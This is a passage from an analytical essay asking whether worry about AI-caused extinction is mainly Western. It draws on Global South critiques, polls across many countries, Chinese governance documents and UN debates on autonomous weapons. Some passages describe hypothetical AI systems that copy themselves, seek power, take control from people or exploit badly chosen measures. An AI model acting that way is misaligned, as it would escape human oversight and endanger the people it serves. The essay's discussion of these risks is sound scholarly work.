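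Mohamed and colleagues give the Asilomar principles of 2017, an early set of guidelines from a conference in California, as an example of a metropole at work. They object that the principles focused on autonomous weapons and the safety of artificial general intelligence without recognising that people in conflict zones in developing countries feel such risks first. That is a little unfair, because the 23 principles also include privacy and widely shared prosperity. Their broader evidence includes a 2019 review of AI ethics guidelines from around the world, which found few from Africa, South and Central America or Central Asia. In the same year, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a G20 declaration on data flows because they did not see their priorities in it.

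They also describe "ethics dumping", in which organisations test a product abroad because the law at home would forbid it or protect people better. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica, they write, tried out its tools in elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, intending to use them later in Britain and the United States. The timing fits Nigeria but not Kenya, since the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's first victory both came in 2016. They argue more convincingly that the company's methods became an international scandal only once Western voters were the targets.

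None of this implies that extinction is a false alarm. Mohamed and colleagues call weapons and the safety of general intelligence "critical issues", but they object to an agenda that leaves little room for anything else. They also warn against reducing the world to "the West and the rest".

*Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (Birhane, 2020) argues that Western technology companies now shape African societies through software, as colonial governments once did by force, and that this software carries its makers' assumptions. Tools that work well in one place can work poorly in another. Mammograms reduce deaths from breast cancer in rich countries, but in sub-Saharan Africa patients tend to be younger, arrive with more advanced disease and have fewer treatments available, so examination by hand serves them better. Similarly, a Rwandan state attorney writes in The New Times that software trained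 on Western finances might refuse a loan for a funeral as irresponsible, when the family sees it as a duty. Birhane rejects the business model but not AI itself, and praises a Kenyan team's program that spots disease in cassava.

But in Birhane's account, critics go unheard because of optimism about technology. At a large technology conference in Tangier in 2019, ministers, diplomats and companies applauded each new application, while the few people who raised possible harms got little attention. If that is typical, African officials who ignore biased software are more likely to have been influenced by promises of progress than by warnings of extinction.

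In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) describe a more direct way for Northern fears to shape policy. Institutions in the North define AI safety largely through existential risk and competition at the frontier, and American officials have used computing power to decide which models need scrutiny. President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, singled out models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A face-recognition system that helps police pick out protesters needs a tiny fraction of that, so its makers can export it without coming near the threshold. This gap matters most in the countries that import such systems. But officials justified the threshold mostly by the danger that people would use AI to make weapons or mount cyberattacks, more than by the danger of rogue machines.

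### Worlds that have already ended

Some critics object to placing the catastrophe in the future. The Potawatomi philosopher Whyte makes this argument about climate change, not AI, in *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene*. Whyte observes that stories of climate disaster usually start from a stable present and move towards collapse. Indigenous peoples in North America have already been through what other people dread: ruined ecosystems, lost species, economic collapse, forced removal and the break-up of their cultures. Some say they now live in what their ancestors would have called a dystopia. Whyte quotes the scholar Lawrence Gross, who writes that "Indians survived the apocalypse".

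In the nineteenth century, for example, the United States forced some Potawatomi to leave the Great Lakes for the Great Plains, about 1,000 miles away. Whyte (2019) explains in *Climate change an unprecedentedly old catastrophe* that they had to adapt quickly to a different climate and ecosystem. They also lost direct contact with the plants and animals around which they had organised their year. The policy analyst Preston Hardison told Whyte that for many Indigenous peoples, losing access to an important species in this way is comparable to its extinction, even though the species survives elsewhere.

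Applied to AI, the argument is a good corrective to talk of catastrophe as something humanity has never known. It also gives the killer-robots story some unwelcome support. The Potawatomi lost control of their future to a more powerful group that wanted their land, and Carlsmith fears that machines could do something similar to everyone. People who have lived through such a loss have less reason than most to assume that the stronger side will be considerate.

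### Is the destruction of one people an existential risk?

If a government used AI to find and kill every member of one people while the rest of humanity survived, it would not be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. He classes genocide as local, and humanity as a whole would keep most of its potential. The Potawatomi removals fit his definition even less, because the Potawatomi survived as a people.

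Genocide clearly counts as an existential risk under the critics' definition, since Singh and Vale ask whether a danger threatens the survival of a population. Whether a forced removal counts depends on whether survival means only that people stay alive, or also that they keep the relationships and institutions that made them a people. The Potawatomi survived in the first sense but lost much of what the second requires, and Gross's phrase describes both the survival and the loss.

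Both definitions have a drawback. Bostrom's can make genocide sound less serious, although the category was never a ranking of wrongs. Measured by expected deaths among people now alive, the certain killing of a million people is worse than a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction. The critics' definition makes existential catastrophes a regular part of history. That may describe colonialism accurately, but anyone who adopts the definition needs a new term for a disaster that leaves no survivors.

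Singh and Vale also argue for their conclusion using Bostrom's own scheme. He counts a "flawed realisation" as an existential catastrophe, in which humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". They propose that a future with ecological collapse and widespread misery among vulnerable populations should qualify, even if it also contains a friendly superintelligence. This is their best argument, and defenders of the definition should probably accept it for a world in which most people could never escape their misery. But the definition covers only irremediable flaws. Poverty, pollution and exploitative contracts can be remedied, and people have remedied many of them, so present harms would qualify only if they became permanent.

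### More to lose, not less

Some researchers from the Global South draw the opposite lesson from the same vulnerability. Abungu and colleagues, several of whom belong to the ILINA Program, a research group led from Kenya, argue that poorer countries have particular reason to worry about highly capable AI. By this they mean systems that match or surpass people at economically valuable work and can pursue long-term goals with little supervision. They set out six dangers:

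- companies bring offshored work home and automate it, which removes the advantage of cheap labour;
- armed groups get better weapons in regions that already have the most conflicts;
- governments with weak courts and a history of repression get cheap, tireless surveillance;
- AI manipulates populations that trust it more and have had less schooling;
- models trained mostly on Western data push other cultures aside;
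- misaligned systems cause mass death, possibly including human extinction.

The first five don't require a misaligned machine, and Singh and Vale could accept most of them. The sixth is the killer-robots story. Abungu and colleagues say that mass deaths in the South would be especially unjust if they came from technology that Northern countries had built and mainly benefited from. They add that extinction would violate the care for future generations found in many Southern traditions, and they cite communities in southern Africa as examples. Someone who holds that value can think the loss of all descendants terrible without relying on Oxford philosophy.

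Their case is weaker on the sixth danger than on the others. A collapse in offshored jobs would hurt poor countries more because they have less to fall back on, but extinction would kill everyone, in rich and poor countries alike. Poor countries would still be more vulnerable to disasters that stop short of extinction, which may be more likely.

Speakers at an African webinar in September 2025 also took both sets of concerns seriously. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* reports that only 26.8 percent of the African states measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. Darlington Akogo of minoHealth AI, who had got an AI agent without safeguards to design toxic substances, argued against waiting for someone to misuse such a tool on a large scale. Scott Timcke agreed that Africa must not neglect the subject, but warned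 that "AI safety without justice is just safety for some". Tombe and Kilungu (2026), in *Priorities for Africa*, likewise see Africa as more exposed to AI's harms and as having little influence over the rules that govern AI.

A sceptic could reply that Northern institutions help to fund and train some of these researchers. Abungu was studying at Cambridge, and a Canadian think tank published the 2024 paper. Given those links, the researchers' concern may not be wholly independent of the Western debate, but that is no reason to think it insincere or mistaken.

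### Thousands of deaths, or 5 percent of GDP

In *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) make the idea of unequal vulnerability testable. They define a severe AI risk as one in which a frontier system, meaning one of the most capable general models, causes critical harm. Harm is critical if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, usually over some months, or if it costs a country 5 percent of its annual gross domestic product (GDP). Hundreds of casualties within weeks also qualify. They based the scale on recent African disasters, such as the violence after Côte d'Ivoire's 2010 election, which killed at least 3,000 people in five months.

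| Who set the threshold | Deaths or injuries | Economic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| California's law on frontier AI | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| New York's law on frontier AI | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
| Ireri and colleagues | Thousands, or hundreds within weeks | 5% of the country's GDP |

Kenya's GDP is about $130 billion, so its threshold is 5 percent of that, or $6.5 billion. An AI failure that cost Kenya $10 billion would take nearly 8 percent of its annual output, which is a severe harm on this measure but far too small to count under the companies' thresholds. A loss large enough to count, say $200 billion, would be about one and a half times Kenya's annual output. Ireri and colleagues expect that Kenya would need decades and an international bailout to recover, whereas Britain, which would lose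 about 6 percent of its output, could get through it by borrowing. They call such a loss "existential" for Kenya, using the word as the critics do, not as Bostrom does.

Five percent of Britain's GDP is about $180 billion, close to the companies' threshold. Their figure is therefore roughly what this rule would give for a large, rich country, and it suits few others. But the rule doesn't always set a lower threshold than the alternatives, since 5 percent of any GDP above $20 billion is more than the $1 billion in the American state laws. The threshold for deaths also doesn't adjust to a country's size. Three thousand deaths would be about one in 80 people in São Tomé and Príncipe and one in 80,000 in Nigeria. One could defend a fixed number on the ground that every life counts equally, though it fits poorly with a financial measure based on the ability to recover.

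Ireri and colleagues separate three factors to trace how a harm might come about. A hazard is the source of danger, a vulnerability is a weakness that lets it do damage, and exposure is where the two meet. Their example is the World Health Organization's global campaign to eradicate malaria, which began in 1955 and used much the same method everywhere. It succeeded in many regions and failed in Africa, where the hazard was the same but health services were weaker and far more people lived with the disease.

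The same reasoning applies to a plan that OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced in January 2026 to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. The hazard is that a model might give wrong advice about an outbreak unlike those in its training data. The vulnerability is that there may be nobody with time to notice the mistake, because sub-Saharan Africa has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, while the World Health Organization recommends 4.45. The number of clinics that rely on the model determines the exposure. People testing the model in a well-staffed American hospital could find the same error and rate it as minor.

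To qualify, a harm must also come suddenly and be one that would not have happened without frontier AI. These two conditions rule out most of what Singh and Vale describe. Electronic waste builds up slowly, call centres would probably shed jobs over several years, and poorly paid moderation is what Ireri and colleagues would call a societal impact. Even a case that involves killing may not meet the conditions. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) recounts the murder of Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor whom gunmen shot outside his home in 2021, three weeks after the first Facebook post that incited violence against him. His son and two other petitioners allege that Meta's algorithms amplified hatred during the Tigray war. Those algorithms were not frontier AI, and it would be very hard to prove that thousands of people would have lived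 without them. The taxonomy supports Singh and Vale's premise about vulnerability but excludes most of the harms they used that premise to highlight. Ireri and colleagues chose the conditions to concentrate scarce resources, and they don't claim that slower harms matter less.

They also asked whether Africa faces its own kind of misalignment, and concluded that it does not. Developers everywhere use the same training methods and similar designs, so a model that exploits a badly chosen measure in London will do the same in Lagos. African conditions might expose a fault that tests elsewhere had missed, for example if a model's safeguards worked in English but failed in a language with little training data. On this account, the hazard in the killer-robots story is not specific to any region, although regions differ greatly in their capacity to withstand a partial disaster.

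Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argue in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* that Southern countries have more influence over whether an AI catastrophe is prevented than most people assume. Some could host the supercomputers or data centres that train dangerous models, and others supply the workers whose ratings teach models how to behave. The influence that comes from supplying workers looks fragile after the Sama case, since Meta could take its contract elsewhere and Kenya could not stop it. Their diplomatic precedent is more promising. Poorer countries, acting together, helped to change how drug patents are applied worldwide by insisting that public health came first, and they did not need large pharmaceutical companies of their own to do it.

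## Western by belief: who worries about extinction

Abungu and colleagues think Africans have particular reason to fear misaligned machines, but nobody knows how many Africans agree. Pollsters have often asked Americans and Europeans about extinction, but elsewhere they have mostly asked whether AI makes people nervous or hopeful. Those answers don't show who fears extinction, because someone can trust today's chatbots and still expect a later machine to kill everyone, or dislike AI only because it threatens their job.

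### Polls about extinction and loss of control

In September 2026 Politico published a poll of six Western countries: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. In each country, between 55 and 65 percent of respondents rated the risk of AI destroying humanity as almost inevitable, substantial or moderate, according to Vesti.az's *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству*, a Russian-language report from Azerbaijan. On average 12 percent chose "almost inevitable", while between 22 and 33 percent thought the risk very low or nonexistent. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 percent of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, though the university's Brian O'Neill said Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others.

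A year earlier YouGov had polled nine Western countries, including all six of Politico's, and got very different results. It asked people to pick the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list. Only 9 to 16 percent in each country picked robots or AI, according to YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*, while 53 to 65 percent picked nuclear war. A year of alarming news may explain some of the difference, but the wording surely explains much of it, since a person can think a danger moderate and still rank three others above it. If two questions can produce answers some 40 points apart in the same countries, comparing countries means little unless pollsters asked the same question in each.

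Pollsters have rarely asked people across many countries whether they worry about extinction from AI. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling* is a database of 1,785 survey questions from 50 countries. Its questions about general feelings towards AI cover 37 countries, but no group of questions on extinction or loss of control covers more than ten.

In the widest survey to mention a machine out of control, which is also one of the oldest, Ipsos asked 24,471 adults in 34 countries whether a rogue AI program was likely to cause problems around the world during 2023. An average of 27 percent said it was, and the World Economic Forum (2023) reported significantly higher figures in India, Indonesia and China. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the worry were Western by belief. But causing problems is much less serious than killing everybody, and Ipsos asked before most people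 had used anything like ChatGPT.

The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, commissioned a poll of 10,659 people in August 2024, with about 2,000 each in the United States, South Africa, Brazil, India and Indonesia. In The Elders' *Existential threats*, 60 percent of respondents call AI a significant threat, compared with 76 percent for climate change. The summary doesn't give the AI figure by country, but even if every American agreed, about half the people in the other four countries must have agreed too. So Americans can't be the only ones who see AI as a threat, although respondents may have been thinking of unemployment or cyberattacks, which concerned roughly 80 percent of them.

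A 2026 survey by the research firm Public First comes closer to the killer-robots story. It covered more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, seven of them emerging economies. Just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control", but they give no figures for that fear by country. They do compare countries on whether people expect AI to make society better. Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic, and Nigerians the most hopeful, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil.

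### Trust, nerves and optimism

Most evidence for a gap between the West and other regions is of this general kind. Ipsos surveyed 13,515 internet users in 16 countries in February and March 2025 for *Click, Trust, Rule* (Hampson, Samson and Simpson, 2025). Trust in AI was far higher in Kenya and South Africa than in North America. In July and August 2025, GlobeScan asked 31,960 people in 33 markets how serious a global problem "the dangers of artificial intelligence" were. *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (GlobeScan, 2026) reports the answers of Generation Z, roughly people in their teens and twenties. The table compares the results for the countries in both surveys.

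| Region in the Ipsos survey | Trust AI overall (Hampson and colleagues) | Generation Z calling AI's dangers "very serious" (GlobeScan) |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 76% | South Africa 39%, Kenya 34% |
| Latin America | 59% | Mexico 33%, Argentina 30%, Brazil 23% |
| Asia-Pacific | 57% | India 40%, Indonesia 39%, Australia 34%, South Korea 21%, Japan 12% |
| Europe | 41% | Britain 30%, Germany 24%, France 18%, Italy 13% |
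| North America | 31% | United States 40%, Canada 27% |

In the last column, young Kenyans and South Africans are more worried than young people in any of the four European countries, though they would have the lowest figures if distrust of AI and fear of its dangers were the same attitude. India ties with the United States at 40 percent, while China, which Ipsos didn't include, is at 13 percent, the same as Italy. The two surveys questioned different people, and GlobeScan's figures cover only the young, but they don't appear to show a divide between the West and the rest of the world.

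Trust in AI may reflect what people hope to get from it. Hampson and colleagues suggest in *Ipsos Global Survey* (2025) that people in emerging economies see AI as a way to get health care and financial services, whereas people in rich ones associate it with lost jobs, bias and disinformation. Across the 16 countries, 52 percent of respondents trusted AI in general, but only 40 percent trusted superintelligence, which the questionnaire described as able to surpass people at generally all tasks. Regional figures for trust in superintelligence would be more useful here than those for AI overall, but the published results give only the total.

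Other large surveys have the same limitation. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 28,333 adults outside the United States, mostly by phone or, in countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and India, in person, so it represents poorer people better than online polls do. But it asked whether people were more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life. Brazil was among the four most concerned countries, with the United States, Italy and Australia, according to Futurism's *Désabusé et Méfiant*.

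Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) ranks South-East Asian countries among the most optimistic about AI, but optimism doesn't rule out fear. In the 32 countries that Ipsos (2026) surveyed, people under 35 were the most likely to be excited about AI (56 percent) and also the most likely to be nervous about it (52 percent). The best long-run data from Latin America are about work. *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025) analyses more than 48,000 answers from 16 countries between 2017 and 2023 and finds that fear of losing jobs to AI was widespread throughout. A 2026 survey of young people in ten African and South Asian countries, reported by Stuff, found that nearly 80 percent expected AI to improve their education. Neither the Latin American data nor this survey can show whether anyone in those regions expects AI to cause human extinction.

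Surveys of experts don't show whether worry about extinction is mainly Western, either. The University College London team surveyed 4,000 AI researchers from more than 90 countries. Of these, 3.4 percent named existential risk as their greatest worry, and another 4 percent named alignment and control. Karanam doesn't compare regions. Among the experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* whose region is known, 79 percent came from North America or Europe, and two people came from Africa.

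### What newspapers in 27 countries reported

News coverage can show which dangers readers are likely to hear about. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles about AI published between January 2022 and October 2024. They began with 1.2 million links, kept those from national news outlets with a political bias rating, and could retrieve 42,853 articles. GPT-4o then found 47,731 harms mentioned in 16,312 of these articles, from 157 outlets. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the harms by hand, and the model sorted the rest into the same categories.

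About half the articles (50.6 percent) mentioned societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, and about a third (32.9 percent) mentioned legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy and discrimination. Only 7.2 percent mentioned existential risks. Articles in every region mentioned societal risks most often, followed by legal ones.

| Region | Articles mentioning societal risks | What else stood out |
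|---|---|---|
| Africa | 55.6% | The lowest share for existential risks |
| Asia | 48.6% | Few mentions of legal and rights-related risks (29.5%) |
| Europe | 52.2% | Existential risks at 9.0%, the joint highest |
| Middle East | 43.0% | Existential risks also at 9.0%; child abuse material, hate speech and other dangerous content at 15.6%, the highest |
| North America | 50.9% | Existential risks at 6.7%, below the overall average |
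| Oceania | 50.2% | The highest share for legal and rights-related risks (38.3%) |

The African result fits the claim that extinction is a Western worry. The other regional results fit it badly, because the Middle East matched Europe, and North America fell below the average. An outlet's political leaning made about as much difference as its region. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks in 9.1 percent of their articles and left-leaning ones in 6.8 percent. In Oceania, the few right-leaning outlets did so in 23.1 percent.

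The study's main weakness is that it covers only English-language articles. An English-language newspaper in Cairo or Delhi serves a particular, often well-off readership, and newspapers in former British colonies may have inherited British habits of reporting. Allaham and colleagues suggest that shared news values and the technology industry's influence may have made English-language coverage more alike everywhere, so the similarity between regions could be partly a product of the sample. The sample also has no articles from Latin America or from behind paywalls. The "existential" category is broader than the killer-robots story, since it includes wars that start after people lose control of AI, and about 15 percent of the model's labels in the hand-checked sample were plainly wrong. The study can't reliably detect small differences between regions, and it measures newspaper coverage rather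 than readers' beliefs.

### China

China is the strongest evidence against the view that only Westerners worry about extinction, because some of its leading scientists and its government have both written about losing control of AI. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, a former president of the search company Baidu, signed the May 2023 statement on extinction. Two months later, Zeng told the UN Security Council that AI posed a risk of human extinction. At the same meeting, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, called for people to remain able to stop AI at critical moments.

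Some of the warnings were joint. After a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Zhang Ya-Qin and Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua professor who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, signed a statement with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It proposed red lines for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or seek undue power. That May, Yao and Zhang published an article in *Science* with Bengio, Hinton and others, warning that an irreversible loss of control could end in human extinction. Wong (2026), of the University of Hong Kong, argued in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* that both countries have a strong interest in assessing these risks together.

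China's official documents are more specific than many Western ones. In September 2024 the country's cybersecurity standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework that describes how a future system might acquire resources by itself, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people. These are the third and fourth premises of the killer-robots story. A second version, published a year later, made guarding against loss of control one of its principles. SOAS China Institute's *Existential Risk* (2025) finds growing Chinese attention to AI safety in both research papers and government documents.

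But a government can list a danger without giving it much weight, and most Chinese work on AI safety concerns prohibited content and data security. The views of a few eminent scientists also don't show what their colleagues think. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that interviewees who knew the Chinese research community described widespread scepticism about an intelligence explosion. One Chinese professor said that companies there were "very application oriented" and didn't think about AI taking over the world. This is hearsay from a handful of people, as the study more or less acknowledges, but it is consistent with other signs.

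Students at elite Chinese universities ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*. Westerners also put AI far behind nuclear war when YouGov gave them a list, so the ranking alone doesn't set the students apart. The better evidence of a difference is that the survey reused translated questions from Western polls and found less worry. In an online discussion of *Survey*, its author said other polls of Chinese citizens pointed the same way, but conceded that there was much less data from China. Elite students are also not a representative sample of the Chinese public.

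The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* describes national pride in Chinese AI and a belief that technology helps people get ahead, along with growing caution among officials and the public. The Elders say that 79 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI development should pause, but they don't name the survey. If the figure is right, many people in China want to slow down a technology they otherwise like, though their reasons might have nothing to do with extinction.

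### Who signs and who attends

In November 2023, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first international AI safety summit, in England. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats it as one of several signs that governments were taking uncontrolled AI more seriously. The signatories included China, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. They agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, through either deliberate misuse or problems keeping AI aligned with human intent. They also mentioned bias and privacy, so a government could have signed because of concerns closer to those of the story's critics.

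India co-chaired the Paris summit in February 2025, where dozens of countries, including India and China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that had much less to do with catastrophe. Britain and the United States refused to sign. A year later India hosted the summit in New Delhi, the first in the Global South. Its organisers set up seven working groups, one on safe and trusted AI and others on subjects such as skills, inclusion and access to computing power. Safety stayed on the programme when a Southern government set it, but no longer dominated. France had moved in the same direction the year before, so the change can't be attributed to the South alone.

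Southern governments have also taken part in the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence on risks from general-purpose AI, chaired by Bengio. Brazil, Chile, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda were among the thirty countries that nominated members of its advisory panel. The first full edition, in January 2025, covered loss of control alongside present harms and reported that experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was. A seat on the panel let these governments comment on the evidence but didn't commit them to the view that extinction is likely. Their votes on autonomous weapons don't commit them to that view either, because those votes concern a different danger.

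### A literature review that finds a divide

Frimpong (2024), in *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension*, asserts the divide more plainly than any of the surveys, with a table that lists existential risk only in the Western row. Frimpong writes that Westerners also worry about jobs, privacy and bias, while Africans fear inequality and dependence on Western technology, people in the Middle East and Latin America fear state surveillance, and the Japanese see AI as a helper.

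The review dates from the autumn of 2024, although it didn't reach the preprint server arXiv until November 2026. It draws on 150 studies published between 2018 and 2023, so most of the polls above are more recent than anything in it. Frimpong acknowledges reading only English-language work and collecting no survey answers or interviews.

A more serious problem is that the review could hardly have found a fear of extinction outside the West. Frimpong sorted the literature under privacy, job losses, government surveillance, economic impact and ethical issues, which left no heading for extinction. The existential risk in the Western row comes mainly from Bostrom's book, which is one philosopher's argument, not evidence about what Westerners think. Frimpong also repeats a claim that fear of AI tends to be greater among people with less digital literacy and less access to technology. But Hampson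 and colleagues found the greatest trust in Kenya and South Africa, although their online sample would have missed the people with the least access.

Frimpong's claims about what critics in each region write are better supported. African critics do worry about dependence and extraction, and Birhane and others have set out this concern at length. But an author who writes about extraction may also worry about extinction, or may never have considered it, and we can't tell which from the review.

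### What follows if the worry is Western, or if it isn't

If better polls showed that few people outside the West feared extinction, some critics would conclude that the fear is a local prejudice. Some defenders would answer that the unworried haven't heard the argument. They could point to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, which found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. Pew also found that about half of adults in Japan, Germany and France had heard a lot about AI, compared with 14 percent in India and 12 percent in Kenya.

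The defenders' answer doesn't hold in general, because awareness and worry don't rise together across countries. Young Indians are more than three times as likely as young Japanese to call AI's dangers very serious. And the experts who know most about safety research may have studied it because they were already worried.

The critics' conclusion fails for a similar reason. A difference in belief between countries is evidence about the danger only if people in those countries have examined the argument and found different strengths or flaws in it. Most respondents haven't examined it. A Chinese researcher's claim that an intelligence explosion is years away is a reason, and someone in California can check it as well as someone in Beijing.

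The opposite mistake is to treat worry in Lahore or Beijing as an independent discovery. News of Politico's poll reached Pakistan within days. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) is a Turkish news agency's report on American opinion, published in a Pakistani newspaper. A day later Express News' *63 فیصد امریکی سمجھتے ہیں کہ اے آئی انسانیت کے ختم کرسکتی* (2026) gave Urdu readers the American result, 63 percent of 2,064 adults, including those who called the risk only moderate. A reader who began to worry that week would have been responding to American opinion. Yao spent decades studying and teaching in the United States before he moved to Tsinghua, and he signed his warnings alongside Bengio, so his concern isn't independent of the Western debate either.

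Someone who hears an argument second-hand can still examine its premises. If a computer scientist of Yao's standing does so and finds the argument serious, his judgement is some evidence for it. Independence matters for witnesses, because five neighbours who each saw smoke are better evidence of a fire than five who heard about it from the same man. Yao's support counts for less, though, if organisers invited him to sign because they knew he already agreed.

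## Autonomous weapons: a fear voiced by governments outside the West

Polls about extinction are scarce outside the West, but governments there have spent more than a decade debating autonomous weapons, which campaigners call "killer robots". Pakistan was the first country to call for a ban, and in November 2026 Russia and the United States did most to prevent treaty talks. This suggests that fear of killing machines is not a specifically Western habit.

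### How a weapon picks a target

A soldier still launches an autonomous weapon and usually chooses its search area and type of target. The weapon then compares what its sensors detect with a stored description and strikes when the match is close enough. The soldier may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when.

Solovyeva and Hynek (2023), in *When stigmatization does not work*, describe an early autonomous weapon, Israel's Harpy, which can circle for hours until it detects a hostile radar and crashes into it. A radar gives off a distinctive signal, but telling an enemy soldier from a farmer is much harder and usually takes software that has learned from examples. Such software "selects" a target only in the sense that it sorts patterns. In one experiment they cite, engineers trained a program on 50 photographs that contained tanks and 50 that did not, then tested it on new ones.

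Autonomous weapons with small error rates can kill many civilians. Suppose an army sends these weapons into a town with 100 fighters and 10,000 civilians. The software recognises 90 percent of the fighters and mistakes only 1 percent of the civilians for fighters. It will mark 90 fighters and 100 civilians for attack, so most of the people it marks will be civilians, even though it classified about 99 percent of the people correctly. One operator could launch hundreds of these weapons, all with the same fault, while a remote pilot can usually fly only one drone at a time.

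The software needs no goals of its own to do this. It also has no obvious way to threaten human survival, because people have to build, load and launch each weapon, and many of the weapons destroy themselves when they strike. An army could commit a massacre with them, but it would run out of weapons long before it could kill everyone.

Supporters argue that autonomous weapons could make war less cruel. ISS Africa's *Is Africa the next frontier for autonomous weapons?* sets out their case that machines could aim more precisely than frightened soldiers and would not loot, rape or take revenge. Requiring a person to approve every strike may also protect civilians less than it seems to, because people tend to trust a computer's judgement over their own.

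### Libya and after

The best-known case comes from Libya. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported on fighting the year before, when forces loyal to the government in Tripoli pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. The panel said drones and autonomous weapons had hunted down their convoys, and named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that carries an explosive charge. It said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

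News reports soon went further than the panel and described the first killing by an autonomous weapon. The panel had described what the Kargu-2 could do, but had not shown that anyone had used it in autonomous mode or that it had killed anyone that way. The manufacturer, STM, said the drone could not attack until an operator pressed a button. STM had an obvious interest in saying so, but the panel published nothing to settle the matter, and ISS Africa still says only that the test "allegedly" took place.

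Later claims are more numerous but often come from interested parties. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker said its drones had carried out a few strikes without human control. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and choose targets by itself. Many other drones in the war in Ukraine are only partly autonomous. A pilot picks the target, and software steers the last stretch in case jamming cuts the connection. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports the activists' assessment that armed drones have struck independently in a few instances but that no army has introduced them widely.

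Drones flown by people have killed far more civilians than autonomous weapons have. ISS Africa quotes an estimate by the research group Drone Wars UK that drones killed nearly 1,000 civilians in Africa in 50 incidents between November 2021 and November 2024, "at an absolute minimum". NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) cites UN figures that drones caused 80 percent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, and adds that people still control such drones, though from very far away. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that attacks over a single weekend killed at least 19 people in Sudan, ten of them children. A ban on autonomous weapons would have prevented few of these deaths, but Deen treats drones in general as autonomous weapons, a common mistake that makes autonomous weapons appear to have killed many more people than they have.

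The deaths do suggest who would be exposed first. Like Singh and Vale, Marriage argues in *AI warfare and power* that people and companies in rich countries own military AI and test it in the Global South. But the suppliers are a more mixed group. Turkey, whose drones changed the course of wars in Libya and Ethiopia, has nearly two-thirds of the world market for armed drones, according to ISS Africa. China, Russia and India also sell weapons to African governments. Testing also happens in Europe, where Ukraine is one of the main testing grounds.

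### Who called for a ban

The campaign began in the West. Human Rights Watch, based in New York, coordinated the coalition that launched in London in April 2013. A month later Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the UN, asked governments to stop developing autonomous weapons until they had agreed on rules. Pakistan responded by calling for a ban, and by the following year Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt and the Holy See had done the same. In 2020 Human Rights Watch counted 30 states in favour of a ban. Austria and the Holy See were the only European ones, and the others were in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

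Regional groups followed. In February 2023, more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states met in Belén, Costa Rica, and called for a binding treaty. West African states made the same call in Freetown, Sierra Leone, in April 2024.

In 2023, the disarmament committee of the UN General Assembly, in which every UN member has a vote, approved a first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, according to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. Computer Weekly reports that Egypt's representative told the committee that algorithms must never have full control over decisions to kill. The table gives the later votes of the full Assembly, with figures from Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024), the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations* and the United Nations' *General Assembly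 Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

| Full Assembly | For | Against | Abstained | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

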